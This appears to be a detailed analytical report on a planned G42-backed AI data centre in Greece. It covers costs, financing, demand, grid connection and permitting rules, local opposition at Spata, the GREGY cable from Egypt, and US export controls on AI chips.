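The number of accelerators depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. The rack power given above for Nvidia's GB300 is 135 kW for 72 accelerators, or just under 2 kW each. At 2 kW each, which leaves something for storage and network equipment, a 100 MW plant would hold about 50,000 accelerators. DAEDALUS's 6.3 MVA for 2,000 chips comes to a little over 3 kW each, which would mean about 32,000 accelerators. That is too low for a new plant, because DAEDALUS's figure covers the whole building, including cooling and some spare capacity.

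That would be around 25 times as many chips as in DAEDALUS, and of a newer and faster type. A data centre that opens in 2029 would probably hold fewer than 50,000, because each generation of chips has tended to draw more power than the last. But those chips would do more work.

### What it might cost

Published plans for data centres in Europe give very different costs for a megawatt.

| Project | Power | Announced cost | € million per MW | Chips included? |
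|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-backed campus in France | Up to 1,000 MW | €30–50 billion | 30–50 | Almost certainly |
| DAMAC and Public Power Corporation, Spata | 12.5 MW | €150 million | 12 | Probably not |
| Public Power Corporation, Kozani | 300 MW | About €2 billion | About 7 | Probably not |
| DAEDALUS, Lavrio | 6.3 MVA | €58.9 million with VAT | About 9 | Yes |

The French figures come from a presidential statement quoted in Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). The information on Spata comes from Maceda's *Dubai billionaire Sajwani's Edgnex Data Centers forms JV to invest $157mln*.

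Most of the spread in cost per MW must come from whether the estimates include the chips. The French estimate is four to seven times the Kozani one, and no difference in concrete or cooling equipment between two European countries could explain that. A landlord who builds halls for tenants counts the land, the building, the power equipment and the cooling, but not the computers, which appear in the tenant's accounts. A government that wants to announce a large AI investment has a strong incentive to include the computers as well.

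Two smaller factors also matter. Spata is a small first phase, and some of its €150 million may pay for land and connections that would also serve the planned expansion to 25 MW. Large sites usually spread such costs over more megawatts. "Capacity" can also mean either the IT load or the site's total power draw, but the two seldom differ by more than about a third in a modern building.

DAEDALUS looks like an exception because it seems cheap even though its cost includes the chips. This is partly because 6.3 MVA is the power the building could draw. If each GH200 uses about 1 kW at full load, the computers need perhaps 2 to 3 MW, and the cost per MW of computing rises above €20 million. GRNET also started with an existing building and bought an older generation of chips.

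At the French rate, the hypothetical 100 MW plant would cost €3–5 billion. The building alone would cost €0.7–1.2 billion at the Kozani and Spata rates. If computers took 70% of the budget, as they did in DAEDALUS, the total would be €2.2–3.9 billion. The two estimates of the total overlap between €3 billion and €3.9 billion. A reasonable working figure is €3.5 billion, with about €1 billion for the building and €2.5 billion for the computers. The computers would then cost €50,000 per accelerator, including its share of servers and networking.

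This estimate could easily be wrong by a third in either direction, but it helps in interpreting future announcements. If the partners announce a 100 MW project with a budget of €1 billion, the budget probably covers a building without computers, and someone else still has to find the larger sum for the chips. On the same figures, about 70% of a €3.5 billion budget would pay for imported computers.

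### How the plant would earn money

Khazna would earn rent from wholesale tenants, who pay for a block of power capacity, say 5 MW for ten years, and normally owe the rent even when their computers are idle. The business is fairly safe once a financially sound tenant has signed, because the building lasts for decades and another tenant can use it later.

Core42 would earn its money from computing. Its AI Cloud platform gives customers self-service access to accelerators, according to Zawya, so they can rent them to train or run models. Core42 also sells managed services, in which its staff prepare customers' data or move their systems to the cloud. These services bring in more revenue per customer and need less hardware, but they require engineers who know the customer's business and, in Greece, preferably the language.

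Renting out accelerators is the risky part. Suppose Core42 spends €2.5 billion on 50,000 of them and they are worth nothing after five years, because newer chips do the same work far more cheaply. Core42 has to recover €500 million a year for the computers alone. That is about €1.14 an hour for each accelerator if customers rent all of them for every hour of the year, or €2.28 if they rent half of those hours. Core42 must also cover rent for the halls, electricity, staff and interest, and competitors abroad will set the price it can charge.

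This is why lenders care about advance contracts. A bank would have little use for 50,000 ageing accelerators in a Greek industrial park, so before it lends it will want to know who has promised to pay for them. If a large, creditworthy customer has signed a five-year contract, repayment depends on that customer. Without such a contract, it depends on the future price of computing, and the bank would lend less, charge more or refuse.

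G42 has arranged demand in advance for at least one foreign project. In Vietnam it joined local companies in a plan for three data centres backed by "consumption commitments" of up to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abu Dhabi's G42 Leads $1 Billion Data Center Project in Vietnam* (2026). The Athens announcements include no such commitments. Core42 could sign a lease with Khazna, but that would mostly move the risk from one G42 company to another. A careful lender to Khazna would still ask who Core42's customers were, or whether Abu Dhabi would guarantee the rent.

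### What the HSBC money covers

Core42's $550 million from HSBC is the only financing that might seem relevant to Greece. It consists of two trade finance facilities, one of $240 million completed in February 2026 and one of $310 million completed in May. Trade finance is credit for buying and delivering goods, and it covers the period between paying a supplier and being paid by a customer. Core42's goods are presumably accelerators and servers.

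Core42 says the facilities will speed up large projects "tied to long-term contracted demand", and mentions deployments under way in Italy and France. HSBC's head of banking in the UAE says the arrangement finances the current deployment and makes it easier for Core42 to fund later ones. So a Greek project might qualify later, but it would first need long-term customer contracts, which it now lacks.

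The sum is also modest for a plant of this kind. It was worth about €490 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. If Core42 spent all of it in Greece, and none in the other countries where it is already working, it could buy about 10,000 accelerators at €50,000 each. That is enough for 20 MW, or a fifth of the hypothetical plant.

### Could Greek customers fill it?

The partners hope to serve banking, telecoms, shipping and government but give no estimate of demand from these sectors, so any test of the idea has to rely on rough numbers.

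Recovering €500 million a year for the computers would take about €50 a year from every person in Greece, before electricity or profit. If 50 large Greek organisations each rented 200 of the newest accelerators around the clock for five years, each would pay at least €2 million a year, and together they would use only 10,000 accelerators, or 20 MW. This assumption seems generous, since 200 accelerators could answer a very large number of questions from a bank's staff and customers, and many shipping companies have small offices.

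The four sectors have different reasons to buy. Banks and ministries hold confidential records and may pay extra to keep them in the country. Telecoms companies could resell computing to smaller firms, which would help Core42 reach customers it doesn't know. Shipping has the weakest reason, because its business is international and a program that plans routes or reads contracts can run just as well in Frankfurt or Dublin as in Attica.

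Most of these customers don't need to rent accelerators. They can pay by use for a finished AI model that runs on the supplier's hardware. The American cloud companies already sell this, and they are expanding in Greece. According to the International Trade Administration's *Greece National AI Strategy*, Microsoft is investing €976 million in three data centres around Athens, Google reportedly plans to spend up to €2.2 billion by 2030, and Amazon has a smaller local site. Microsoft is an awkward rival for Core42 because it is also a shareholder in G42 and a partner in its cloud business. The two could cooperate in Greece. For example, Core42 could sell sovereign cloud services that run partly on Microsoft's equipment, but this would reduce the need for a separate data centre.

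However, demand from the same 50 organisations could grow several times over by the time a plant opens, because AI agents use much more computing for each task than a chatbot that answers one question. The Greek state could also become a large customer if the pilot projects with Presight and Inception42 turned into national services. Mitsotakis said at the DAEDALUS inauguration that Greece's opportunity lay mainly in applications and that it did not aim to compete with the American companies on the most advanced models. If he is right, Greek demand will be for running models, which is steadier than training and suits a local data centre fairly well.

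Still, Greek demand alone seems likely to be closer to 10 to 30 MW than 100 MW for the next few years. DAMAC and Public Power Corporation chose to start with 12.5 MW at Spata. A plant of that size would be a sensible project for Copelouzos Group and might cost several hundred million euros, including chips. Anything near 100 MW would need a foreign customer, most likely an AI developer or large cloud company that wanted capacity in the EU and could get it sooner or more cheaply in Greece than elsewhere. Such a customer would care more about when the plant could get electricity, and at what price, than about Greek banks and ministries.

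## Electricity, land and local opposition

A data centre needs a grid connection and a contract to buy electricity, and in Greece the connection is harder to get. The grid around Athens, where the Copelouzos–G42 data centre may be built, has little spare capacity. A large data centre there seems unlikely to open before 2030. GREGY, the power cable from Egypt that Copelouzos Group is promoting, would probably not be ready in time to supply it when it opens.

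### How much capacity Greece has

Figures for Greek data centres range from 30 MW to 5,000 MW because they measure different things. The lowest are estimates by GRDCA, the trade association of data-centre builders and operators, published in Proto Thema. The highest, reported by newsit.gr, are requests to the two network operators. IPTO (ADMIE in Greek) runs the high-voltage transmission system, and HEDNO (DEDDIE) runs the local distribution network.

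| Stage | Capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | About 30 MW | GRDCA |
| Under construction or well advanced | 40–60 MW | GRDCA |
| Announced plans | About 200 MW | GRDCA |
| Requests for connection to the transmission system | About 5,000 MW | IPTO |
| Requests for connection to the distribution network | 220 MW | HEDNO |

The announced plans evidently leave out the 300 MW project at Kozani in northern Greece, which is larger than that whole category.

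Insider.gr, a Greek business site, gives a very different figure of about 520 MW across eight operating data centres, which is almost certainly wrong. GRDCA puts the industry's share of Greek electricity use at about 0.1%, but 520 MW of data centres would use more than 4% even at half load. The consultancy PwC found investor interest in just over 1 GW, which an AFP report in Arab News describes as more than 20 times the current level. That implies less than about 50 MW today.

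Requests to IPTO totaled only 1.2 GW at the end of 2025. Greece used 51.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, an average of 5.8 GW, so investors have now asked for almost as much power as the whole country uses on average. Most of these projects will probably never be built, because until now investors could hold a place in the queue without proving that they had money or permits.

### How a project gets its permits and its connection

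In November 2026 parliament passed an electricity-market law with new rules for data centres, HuffPost Greece reported. The amounts below come from the energy ministry's October consultation draft, as described by Infocom. The ministry's later summary, published by ienergeia.gr, keeps the draft's main principles, but some of the amounts may have changed before the vote.

| Step | Who decides | Time or cost |
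|---|---|---|
| Land, bought or leased for at least ten years | The owner, within national and local zoning | Varies |
| Environmental study | For a recent project near Athens, the Decentralised Administration of Attica, after an opinion from the regional council | 18–24 months and €2.5–5 million, including the building papers |
| Preliminary building approval | Normally the municipal building office | Included above |
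| Connection offer | HEDNO up to 10 MW, normally IPTO above that | Guarantee of €200,000 per MW; the offer lasts three years |
| Power purchase contract | Buyer and seller | Within 12 months of the offer |
| Connection contract and construction | The network operator; the building office for the final permit | About two years of building work at Kozani |

According to Infocom, the estimate of 18–24 months comes from GRDCA, as part of its complaint that investors have to prepare all these documents before they know how much power they can get. The association has an interest in making the process sound slow. But a full environmental study has to describe a specific plant on a specific site, and Khazna, Core42 and Copelouzos Group have not named a site. Any review of foreign ownership would add to the 18–24 months.

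At the ratio planned for Kozani, the previous section's hypothetical plant with 100 MW of IT load would draw up to 125 MW from the grid, so its owners would have to give IPTO a bank guarantee of €25 million. They would also need annual turnover above €375 million in at least one of the last three years. They should meet this requirement if G42's companies become shareholders, because the test counts the turnover of shareholders and affiliates.

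Ienergeia.gr reports that an increase of more than 10% in a project's maximum power counts as a new application. The partners therefore could not get a small connection for one or two halls and simply enlarge it when customers arrived. They would have to reserve the full amount at the start and complete the connection within three years, or five if they paid for an extension. If they stopped after a fifth of the 125 MW, they could lose about €14–15 million of the guarantee, and the connection offer and contract would lapse. Data4, a French company with a partly operating centre at Paiania, east of Athens, has raised a similar concern and asked the ministry to exempt all the power in its contract, including the part it does not use yet.

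The rules favour data centres below 20 MW or above 200 MW over those in between. Those below 20 MW need no full environmental study. For those above 200 MW, IPTO examines the request ahead of other data centres, provided that the investor covers at least 80% of maximum demand with new power plants that can run on request, or with storage. In Newmoney's view, the government tailored this priority to the Kozani project.

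The new guarantee may nevertheless help a latecomer. Investors with pending requests get 12 months to complete their files, and requests in Attica, the region around Athens, total about 500 MW. If all of these went ahead, the investors would have to provide €100 million in guarantees. Some will surely drop out, so Copelouzos Group could find a shorter queue in late 2027 than it would today.

### A site in Attica

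The only indication of a location is still an unconfirmed Newsbeast report of a data centre to be built in stages, probably in Attica. The same article describes the memorandum's aim as a series of data centres in Greece, which could include sites in other regions.

Attica would suit customers because most Greek banks, ministries and shipping companies have their head offices there, as do the telecoms networks that would carry the traffic. But PwC found only 180 MW of spare grid capacity in Attica in the spring, compared with 630 MW in Western Macedonia and 605 MW in Thessaly, according to Newmoney. Insider.gr's sources call Attica saturated and say investors no longer apply there. The two accounts are compatible because requests already in the queue total almost three times the 180 MW.

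Even without a queue, the hypothetical plant would take most of the spare capacity PwC found. At Kozani's ratio of grid power to IT load, it would need 125 MW. The developers of Olive, a data centre planned at Spata near Athens airport, want up to 80 MW from the grid for 46 MW of IT load. At that higher ratio, the plant would need 174 MW, nearly all the spare capacity.

Under the draft law, IPTO will assess its main substations every two months, and the energy regulator will publish how full they are. If a substation is full, IPTO can refuse a connection, offer one elsewhere or require the investor to pay for new infrastructure. The draft also introduces flexible connections, in which customers agree to let the operator cut their supply within set limits, without compensation. That could work for training an AI model, which engineers can pause and resume, but would work badly for a bank's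 customer service.

In its draft plan for 2027–2036, IPTO points investors to Thessaly, Western Macedonia and Central Greece, where power plants produce a lot of electricity, ienergeia.gr reports. Distance from Athens matters little for most AI services, because a signal crosses a few hundred kilometres of optical fibre in a few milliseconds, far less time than a model takes to write an answer. If Copelouzos Group wants 100 MW soon, it seems to have strong reason to build outside Attica.

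A national plan for industry, which ministers signed in 2026, names two business zones at Spata as possible sites for data centres. Infocom notes that this does not license any particular project. The plan lists data centres there alongside other activities in the lighter environmental category, which suggests that the zones were meant for smaller buildings than a big plant would need. The plan also mentions a business park with free land at Keratea, further south, but not specifically as a site for data centres.

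### GREGY, the cable from Egypt

GREGY, which Newsbeast's sources suggest could supply the data centre, is a direct-current link that would carry 3,000 MW from Egypt to mainland Greece. Elica, a subsidiary of the Copelouzos group, is developing it. The electricity would come from 8.5 GW of new wind and solar plants that the group is developing in Egypt, about three-quarters of it wind, according to news.gr. Wind and solar plants seldom run at their maximum, so building almost three times the cable's capacity could keep the cable fairly full for much of the day and night.

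GREGY is still at the study stage. In January 2026 the European Commission approved a €9.56 million grant for the next studies, Newsbeast reports. In July Elica was inviting firms to express interest in the environmental study, according to sofokleous10.gr's *GREGY Interconnector* (2026). The tenders for that study, for a seabed survey and for the construction work on land were still under way in September, according to Newsbeast's *Το εμβληματικό έργο GREGY στο Συνέδριο του Ελληνο-Αμερικανικού Εμπορικού Επιμελητηρίου* (2026).

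GREGY has political support. It is on the EU's list of priority energy projects, and a bill in the US Congress names it as important for European energy security. But the known grant is very small compared with the likely cost. IPTO's plan implies that a second cable between Greece and Italy would cost about €1.9 billion. GREGY would cross a much wider stretch of sea, so a reasonable guess is several billion euros, not including the wind farms in Egypt.

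After the studies, Elica needs permits in two countries, lenders, buyers for the electricity and a manufacturer with free capacity. Making and laying the cable would then take several years. Judging by these steps, the early 2030s look like the earliest realistic completion date, though large undersea cables often take longer than their developers expect.

GREGY therefore can't supply a data centre that opens in 2029 or 2030. Even a finished cable would not solve the problem in Attica, since the data centre would still need its own connection to the Greek grid. GREGY might later provide a cheaper energy contract. The data centre's 125 MW would be only about 4% of what the cable can carry, so Elica would need many other buyers. For now, the prospect of power from the cable helps promote AI data centres, and their demand for power helps make the case for the cable.

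In the meantime the plant would run on ordinary electricity from the Greek grid. At full load it would use about 0.97 TWh a year, nearly 2% of national consumption, if it were as efficient as the one planned for Kozani. The draft law requires data centres to cover at least 60% of their annual use with renewable energy, which would be 0.58 TWh for this plant. Roughly 390 MW of solar panels would produce that much in Greece, assuming 1,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year from each megawatt. The large solar project that Masdar is buying would be enough, if Masdar has not already promised its output to others. Copelouzos Group also has a renewables business and could presumably supply some of the power.

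But the 60% is an annual total. A data centre that buys solar power still needs gas plants, hydropower, batteries or imports at night. EVIKEN, which represents large industrial consumers, calls annual matching essentially an accounting exercise and wants proof for every 15 minutes, according to Newmoney. EVIKEN's members compete with data centres for electricity, but it is right that an annual total doesn't show whether renewable power was available when the data centre needed it.

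### Kozani as a comparison

The Kozani project shows how much detail the G42 plan lacks. Public Power Corporation (PPC), Greece's main electricity company, wants to build a data centre for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the former coal yard of the Agios Dimitrios power station. PPC's 737-page environmental study went out for public consultation in November 2026. Infocom's *Σε διαβούλευση η ΜΠΕ για το κέντρο δεδομένων 300 MW της ΔΕΗ* (2026) gives these figures:

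| Feature | Planned at Kozani |
|---|---|
| IT load | 240 MW, in 20 halls of 12 MW |
| Maximum draw from the grid | About 300 MW |
| Electricity use at full load | 2.33 TWh a year |
| Site | About 45 hectares |
| Water | 208,540 cubic metres a year, nearly all for cooling |
| Backup | 144 diesel generators, with fuel for up to 24 hours |
| Construction | 24 months; first phase due to operate by the end of 2028 |

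The two power figures leave 60 MW for cooling and other losses, equal to a quarter of the IT load. Over a full year, according to the study, cooling and other losses should use only about 11% as much electricity as the computers. The annual share is lower because PPC has to size the connection for the hour of highest demand, and on most days the cooling runs well below its maximum.

PPC's big advantage is the old coal plant's grid connection. The plant once fed more than 1,550 MW into IPTO's adjacent 400-kilovolt substation, ot.gr reports, and that capacity is now idle. PPC needs to add two underground lines and some transformers. Copelouzos Group would have to find a site with a similar connection, and former power stations are probably the best candidates. DAEDALUS, the state's supercomputer at Lavrio, is also housed in a former power station.

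The Kozani project is not yet certain. PPC's announcement, published in HuffPost Greece's *Η ΔΕΗ υπογράφει Μνημόνιο Συνεργασίας με την Amazon Web Services*, describes its memorandum with AWS as binding and says it includes a 15-year lease, but makes every commercial term subject to definitive agreements, a grid connection and official approvals. PPC's chief executive, Giorgos Stassis, told analysts in November that he expected the connection terms within weeks, according to Newmoney. *На месте угольной электростанции в Греции построят дата-центр Amazon на 300 МВт*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the final grid agreement in the first quarter of 2027 and the start of construction that summer. These dates are consistent if the final grid agreement follows the connection terms by a few months.

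In April 2025, PPC planned to supply the data centre directly from its own power stations, including new gas units, to avoid burdening the national grid (Infocom, *Το σχέδιο της ΔΕΗ για Mega Data Center στη Δυτική Μακεδονία*, 2025). It now plans a grid connection and long-term renewable power contracts with AWS instead.

The planned opening is about 44 months after that announcement. If Copelouzos Group and G42 moved at the same speed from October 2026, they would open in mid-2030. They start with less than PPC, which already owned its land, had a substation beside it and was talking to large cloud companies. The partners could save time by buying a project that already has permits and a connection offer. But under the draft, a change of owner may count as a new application. They would therefore probably have to buy the company that holds the offer, and it is unclear whether the rule would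 apply to that too.

### The dispute at Spata

If the partners choose Attica, they can expect neighbours to object. Spata, about 20 kilometres east of Athens, has three data centres under construction or close to it, and residents of the small community of Christoupoli are fighting them.

| Project | Power | State in late 2026 | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPC and DAMAC | 12.5 MW, later perhaps 25 MW | Concrete shell | Originally 2026 |
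| Microsoft | 19.2 MW | Under construction | 2028 |
| Olive (Dromeus Capital and Apto) | 46 MW of IT load, up to 80 MW from the grid | Environmental approval; construction due to start within months | First phase 2028 |

The PPC–DAMAC centre is the closest precedent for the G42 plan. Like that plan, it pairs a Greek energy company (45%) with an investor from the UAE (55%), according to in.gr's *Πυρετός των data center στην Ανατολική Αττική* (2026). The centre is late, and AFP does not explain why. The delay may have nothing to do with the court case, but a 12.5 MW centre was supposed to be the easier kind to build.

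In 2025, nearly 40 residents challenged the data-centre permits at the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, which is due to hear the case in February 2027. They argue that the authorities have allowed industrial buildings in an area zoned for commerce. Terna, a contractor on Microsoft's site, supported that argument when it called the centre there an "industrial-type facility". According to Liberal.gr, the residents also want the court to examine the rule that exempts data centres below 20 MW from a full environmental study. PPC and DAMAC's centre used this exemption. The residents say nobody has assessed the combined effect of several such buildings in one place.

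This second argument matters more for other investors, because a win for the residents on zoning may affect only Spata. If the court strikes down the exemption, every small data centre in Greece will need a longer study, including a small first stage by Copelouzos Group and G42. The larger plant would need a full study in any case.

Noise is the main everyday complaint. Cooling fans run day and night, and one resident's house is less than 200 metres from the PPC–DAMAC site. Residents want a firm limit of 50 decibels around the Olive centre, but the environmental approval of January 2026 does not mention that limit, according to Infocom's *Περιβαλλοντική έγκριση για το data center Olive στα Σπάτα με ενστάσεις* (2026). The developers plan a four-metre sound barrier around the rooftop cooling equipment, and enclosures for the coolers and generators. They expect these measures to reduce noise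 by up to 10 decibels, which most people would hear as about half as loud. Whether this is enough depends on how loud the equipment is without them. Residents told AFP that one of the companies had advised them to shut their windows and turn on the air-conditioning.

Water is probably a smaller problem than many residents fear, at least over a whole year. GRDCA says that most Greek data centres use air cooling and closed circuits, which need little water. Kozani would use more. Its cooling, scaled down to 100 MW of IT load, would take about 85,000 cubic metres a year, roughly the household use of 1,500 people at 150 litres a day each. But Elissavet Feloni, an engineer at the University of West Attica, points out that large operators' evaporative systems need water on only about 15% of days, during heatwaves, when reservoirs are under most strain. If the plant used all its water on those days,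 its daily use would match that of about 10,000 people. A town with a full reservoir could easily supply this, but a dry part of Attica in August might not be able to.

The developers and the government mainly argue that the projects serve the national interest. PPC says its Spata centre will connect Europe, Asia and Africa, and Mitsotakis wants Greece to be a regional data hub. The industrial plan, which names two Spata zones, now also supports the government's case, but ministers signed it after residents had gone to court, and it may not protect older permits. In parliament, the opposition party PASOK proposed minimum distances from homes and strict noise limits, Dnews reports.

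Legal challenges can delay a project even when the developer wins. Liberal.gr reports that disputes over Greek wind farms often took more than five years to settle. Investors had three years to complete a grid connection, or five with an extension, so they could lose the connection while waiting for a ruling.

### Who pays for the grid

George Papandreou, a former socialist prime minister, warned parliament in October 2026 that data centres can strain the grid, raise the cost of the infrastructure it needs and "pass part of that cost on to consumers".

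In arguing for the new law, the energy ministry addressed part of this, though not as a reply to him. Investors must pay the full cost of their connection and of any grid reinforcement needed only because of them. The draft also protects other customers by keeping these sums out of the regulated asset base, the investments on which the grid operators IPTO and HEDNO earn a return through everyone's bills. The nationalist party Greek Solution still wanted an explicit guarantee for household bills, according to iefimerida.gr's *Mε τις ψήφους της ΝΔ εγκρίθηκε το ν/σ*. PASOK's spokesman objected to leaving such projects to memoranda like the one between Amazon and PPC, without knowing what the local community would gain.

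A connection charge can't cover a data centre's effect on electricity prices. In the wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour normally sets the price for all electricity sold then. A data centre adds demand around the clock, so in some hours the market will need a more expensive plant, often a gas-fired one, and every buyer will pay more. New wind and solar farms push prices down in other hours. The overall effect depends on whether the data centre's power contracts lead to new plants or only cover the output of existing ones, which is why EVIKEN wants new capacity for all of a data centre's consumption.

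The size of the effect depends on how much the industry grows, and GRDCA's forecast of its electricity use looks too low. The forecast suggests that 200–250 MW of IT load would use close to 1% of Greek electricity, which would be true only if the computers ran at about a quarter of their capacity. According to PPC's study, Kozani alone, with 240 MW, would use 4–5% of annual demand and still be a small project for the national system. A 100 MW plant for Copelouzos Group and G42 would add a little under 2%, which might be hard to notice on a household bill. If AWS took up its option to expand Kozani to 1 GW, that site could use about 15% as much electricity as the whole country does now.

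## Permissions for chips, foreign ownership and data

Under current US rules, sending accelerators to Greece doesn't require an export licence merely because G42 would own or run the data centre. An export licence is the US government's permission to send controlled chips to a given country, owner or user. Greece would probably screen the investment if G42 took a significant stake, but the government seems unlikely to block it. Control of data is harder to settle because, even if Greek law limits where records go, the company that runs the machines would still be subject to orders issued in Abu Dhabi or Washington.

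### US licences for chips sent to Greece

American export law applies to AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because American companies design them and the factory depends on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which shipments need a licence. It sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close partners such as Greece. The D groups contain countries the US government has various concerns about, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

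BIS mainly looks at where the chips are going and where the company receiving them has its headquarters. In a July 2026 rule about the UAE, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS explained that it was enforcing the licence requirement for most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It was also enforcing it anywhere in the world for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A Greek data centre belonging to G42 falls outside both tests, since Greece is in none of these groups and the UAE was in D:3 and D:4 but not D:5. So even before July, G42 needed a licence for chips delivered to Abu Dhabi but not for the same chips delivered to Athens.

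A second rule, in November 2026, did not change this result. BIS formally withdrew a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published but nobody had enforced. It kept the older requirements, which covered about 40 countries, and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

| Destination | Owner or use | Licence needed in December 2026? |
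|---|---|---|
| Greece | Greek or UAE owner, no large Chinese customers | No |
| Greece | Company with its ultimate parent in China | Yes |
| Greece | Any owner, with a large volume of computing going to Chinese companies | Yes |
| UAE | G42 or Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| UAE | Other UAE companies without BIS approval | Yes |

The UAE's new export status has limited relevance to the Greek plan. In July BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with exceptions for government agencies and approved companies. G42 and Core42 received a 270-day approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. That approval covers deliveries inside the UAE. If it lapsed in April, Core42 could still buy chips for Greece on the same terms as before, and would need permission only to move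 them to Abu Dhabi later.

AMD's chips need the same approvals as Nvidia's, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), so choosing another American supplier wouldn't change much.

The plant probably can't open before 2030, so the rules could easily change before anyone orders chips for it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the November list, and BIS can write to individual companies requiring a licence for particular customers or destinations. Greece is unlikely to be added to the list, but a letter about G42 is more plausible if relations with Washington deteriorate. Licensing can also be slow. In 2024 Core42 waited through a lengthy approval process for an Nvidia supercomputer, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. During such a delay, a landlord can lease an empty hall to someone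 else, but a computing company with a loan would struggle to repay it.

### Chinese customers and the November rule

The chips could still need a licence if the data centre sells much computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese AI developers can't freely import the best American chips, but they can rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

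BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. It scores a chip by multiplying the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, because it can do roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

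It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. At Nvidia's advertised peak of about 15,000 trillion operations on 4-bit numbers, a GB300 accelerator scores 60,000, so 200 of them reach it. Those 200 would fill fewer than three of the racks described earlier and make up 0.4% of the 50,000 accelerators in the hypothetical 100 MW plant. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the withdrawn Biden rule would have allowed companies to export more than twice as much without a licence.

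The calculation seems to add up all the customers from these countries rather than allow 12 million units for each. It also combines "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as one pool. This is awkward for Core42, whose interim chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, described its AI cloud in January as "a mesh of sovereign compute and cloud environments" in North America, Europe and the UAE, according to G42 (2026). If the Greek plant joined such a pool, a Chinese customer in France could count towards the same total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Core42 could do this, but it would then be less able to use idle chips at one site for work from another.

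Chinese state companies own stakes in Greek infrastructure. The shipping group COSCO owns 67% of the Piraeus Port Authority, so the port company would count as having an ultimate parent in China. State Grid owns 24% of IPTO, the network operator that would have to connect the data centre. That minority stake doesn't make State Grid the parent, but suppliers have to ask about direct and indirect ownership or control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads this as wider than a search for the ultimate parent. A Greek shipowner who only buys vessels from a Chinese yard shouldn't have a problem.

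Core42 would have to find out who owns its larger customers and keep records of the checks. It would also have to ask some of them what they are using the computing for, because the rule covers indirect supply. For example, if a German start-up rented 300 GB300 accelerators in Greece to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the computing would count as Chinese. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the self-service side of Core42's business.

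If Core42 couldn't answer its supplier's questions, the supplier would have to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If Core42 started with only European customers and later sold enough capacity to a Chinese company, it would then need permission for chips it already owned, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). One exception covers computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

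These rules should matter little if the plant serves Greek banks and ministries. They matter more for a 100 MW plant, which would need a large foreign customer. Chinese developers would have been natural candidates because they have few other ways to use the newest chips, but serving them now requires applying for a licence, and nobody can predict the outcome. BIS also argues that an older control already applied whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster thinks several of the agency's claims about past arrangements can be contested, but a lender would probably have avoided a Chinese main tenant anyway.

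The rule may not be entirely lawful, and a court might limit it. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, which hasn't become law. G42 is very unlikely to sue, because it needs so much from BIS in the UAE. Greece also has a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has mentioned import restrictions and a lower export status as possible responses.

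### G42's standing in Washington

Much of this stems from a suspicion that G42 might give Chinese companies a way to reach American technology. In 2024 the group shed Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency site and gives no details, so this is weak evidence of how fully G42 cut its Chinese ties. Microsoft's investment in April 2024 came with an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board.

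In February 2026 G42 offered a further safeguard, a system that would track the use of American chips and verify who was using them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system before a House committee as a possible model for other large companies. The system is voluntary, and G42 had only agreed to build it when Helberg spoke. The administration also wanted the UAE's investment, so its praise is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be.

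G42's standing is now better than at almost any time in its history, but it depends on an unclear condition. To keep receiving chips in the UAE without licences, G42 and Core42 have to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for fresh approval. BIS hasn't explained what that means. It could mean registering in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares. American export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how seriously to take it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026).

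Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. June Park, a political economist, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its approval than to restructure the company for it. Her argument is good, because a sale would mean giving up the UAE's best-known technology company and the application route remains open. BIS has promised to answer such applications within about a month.

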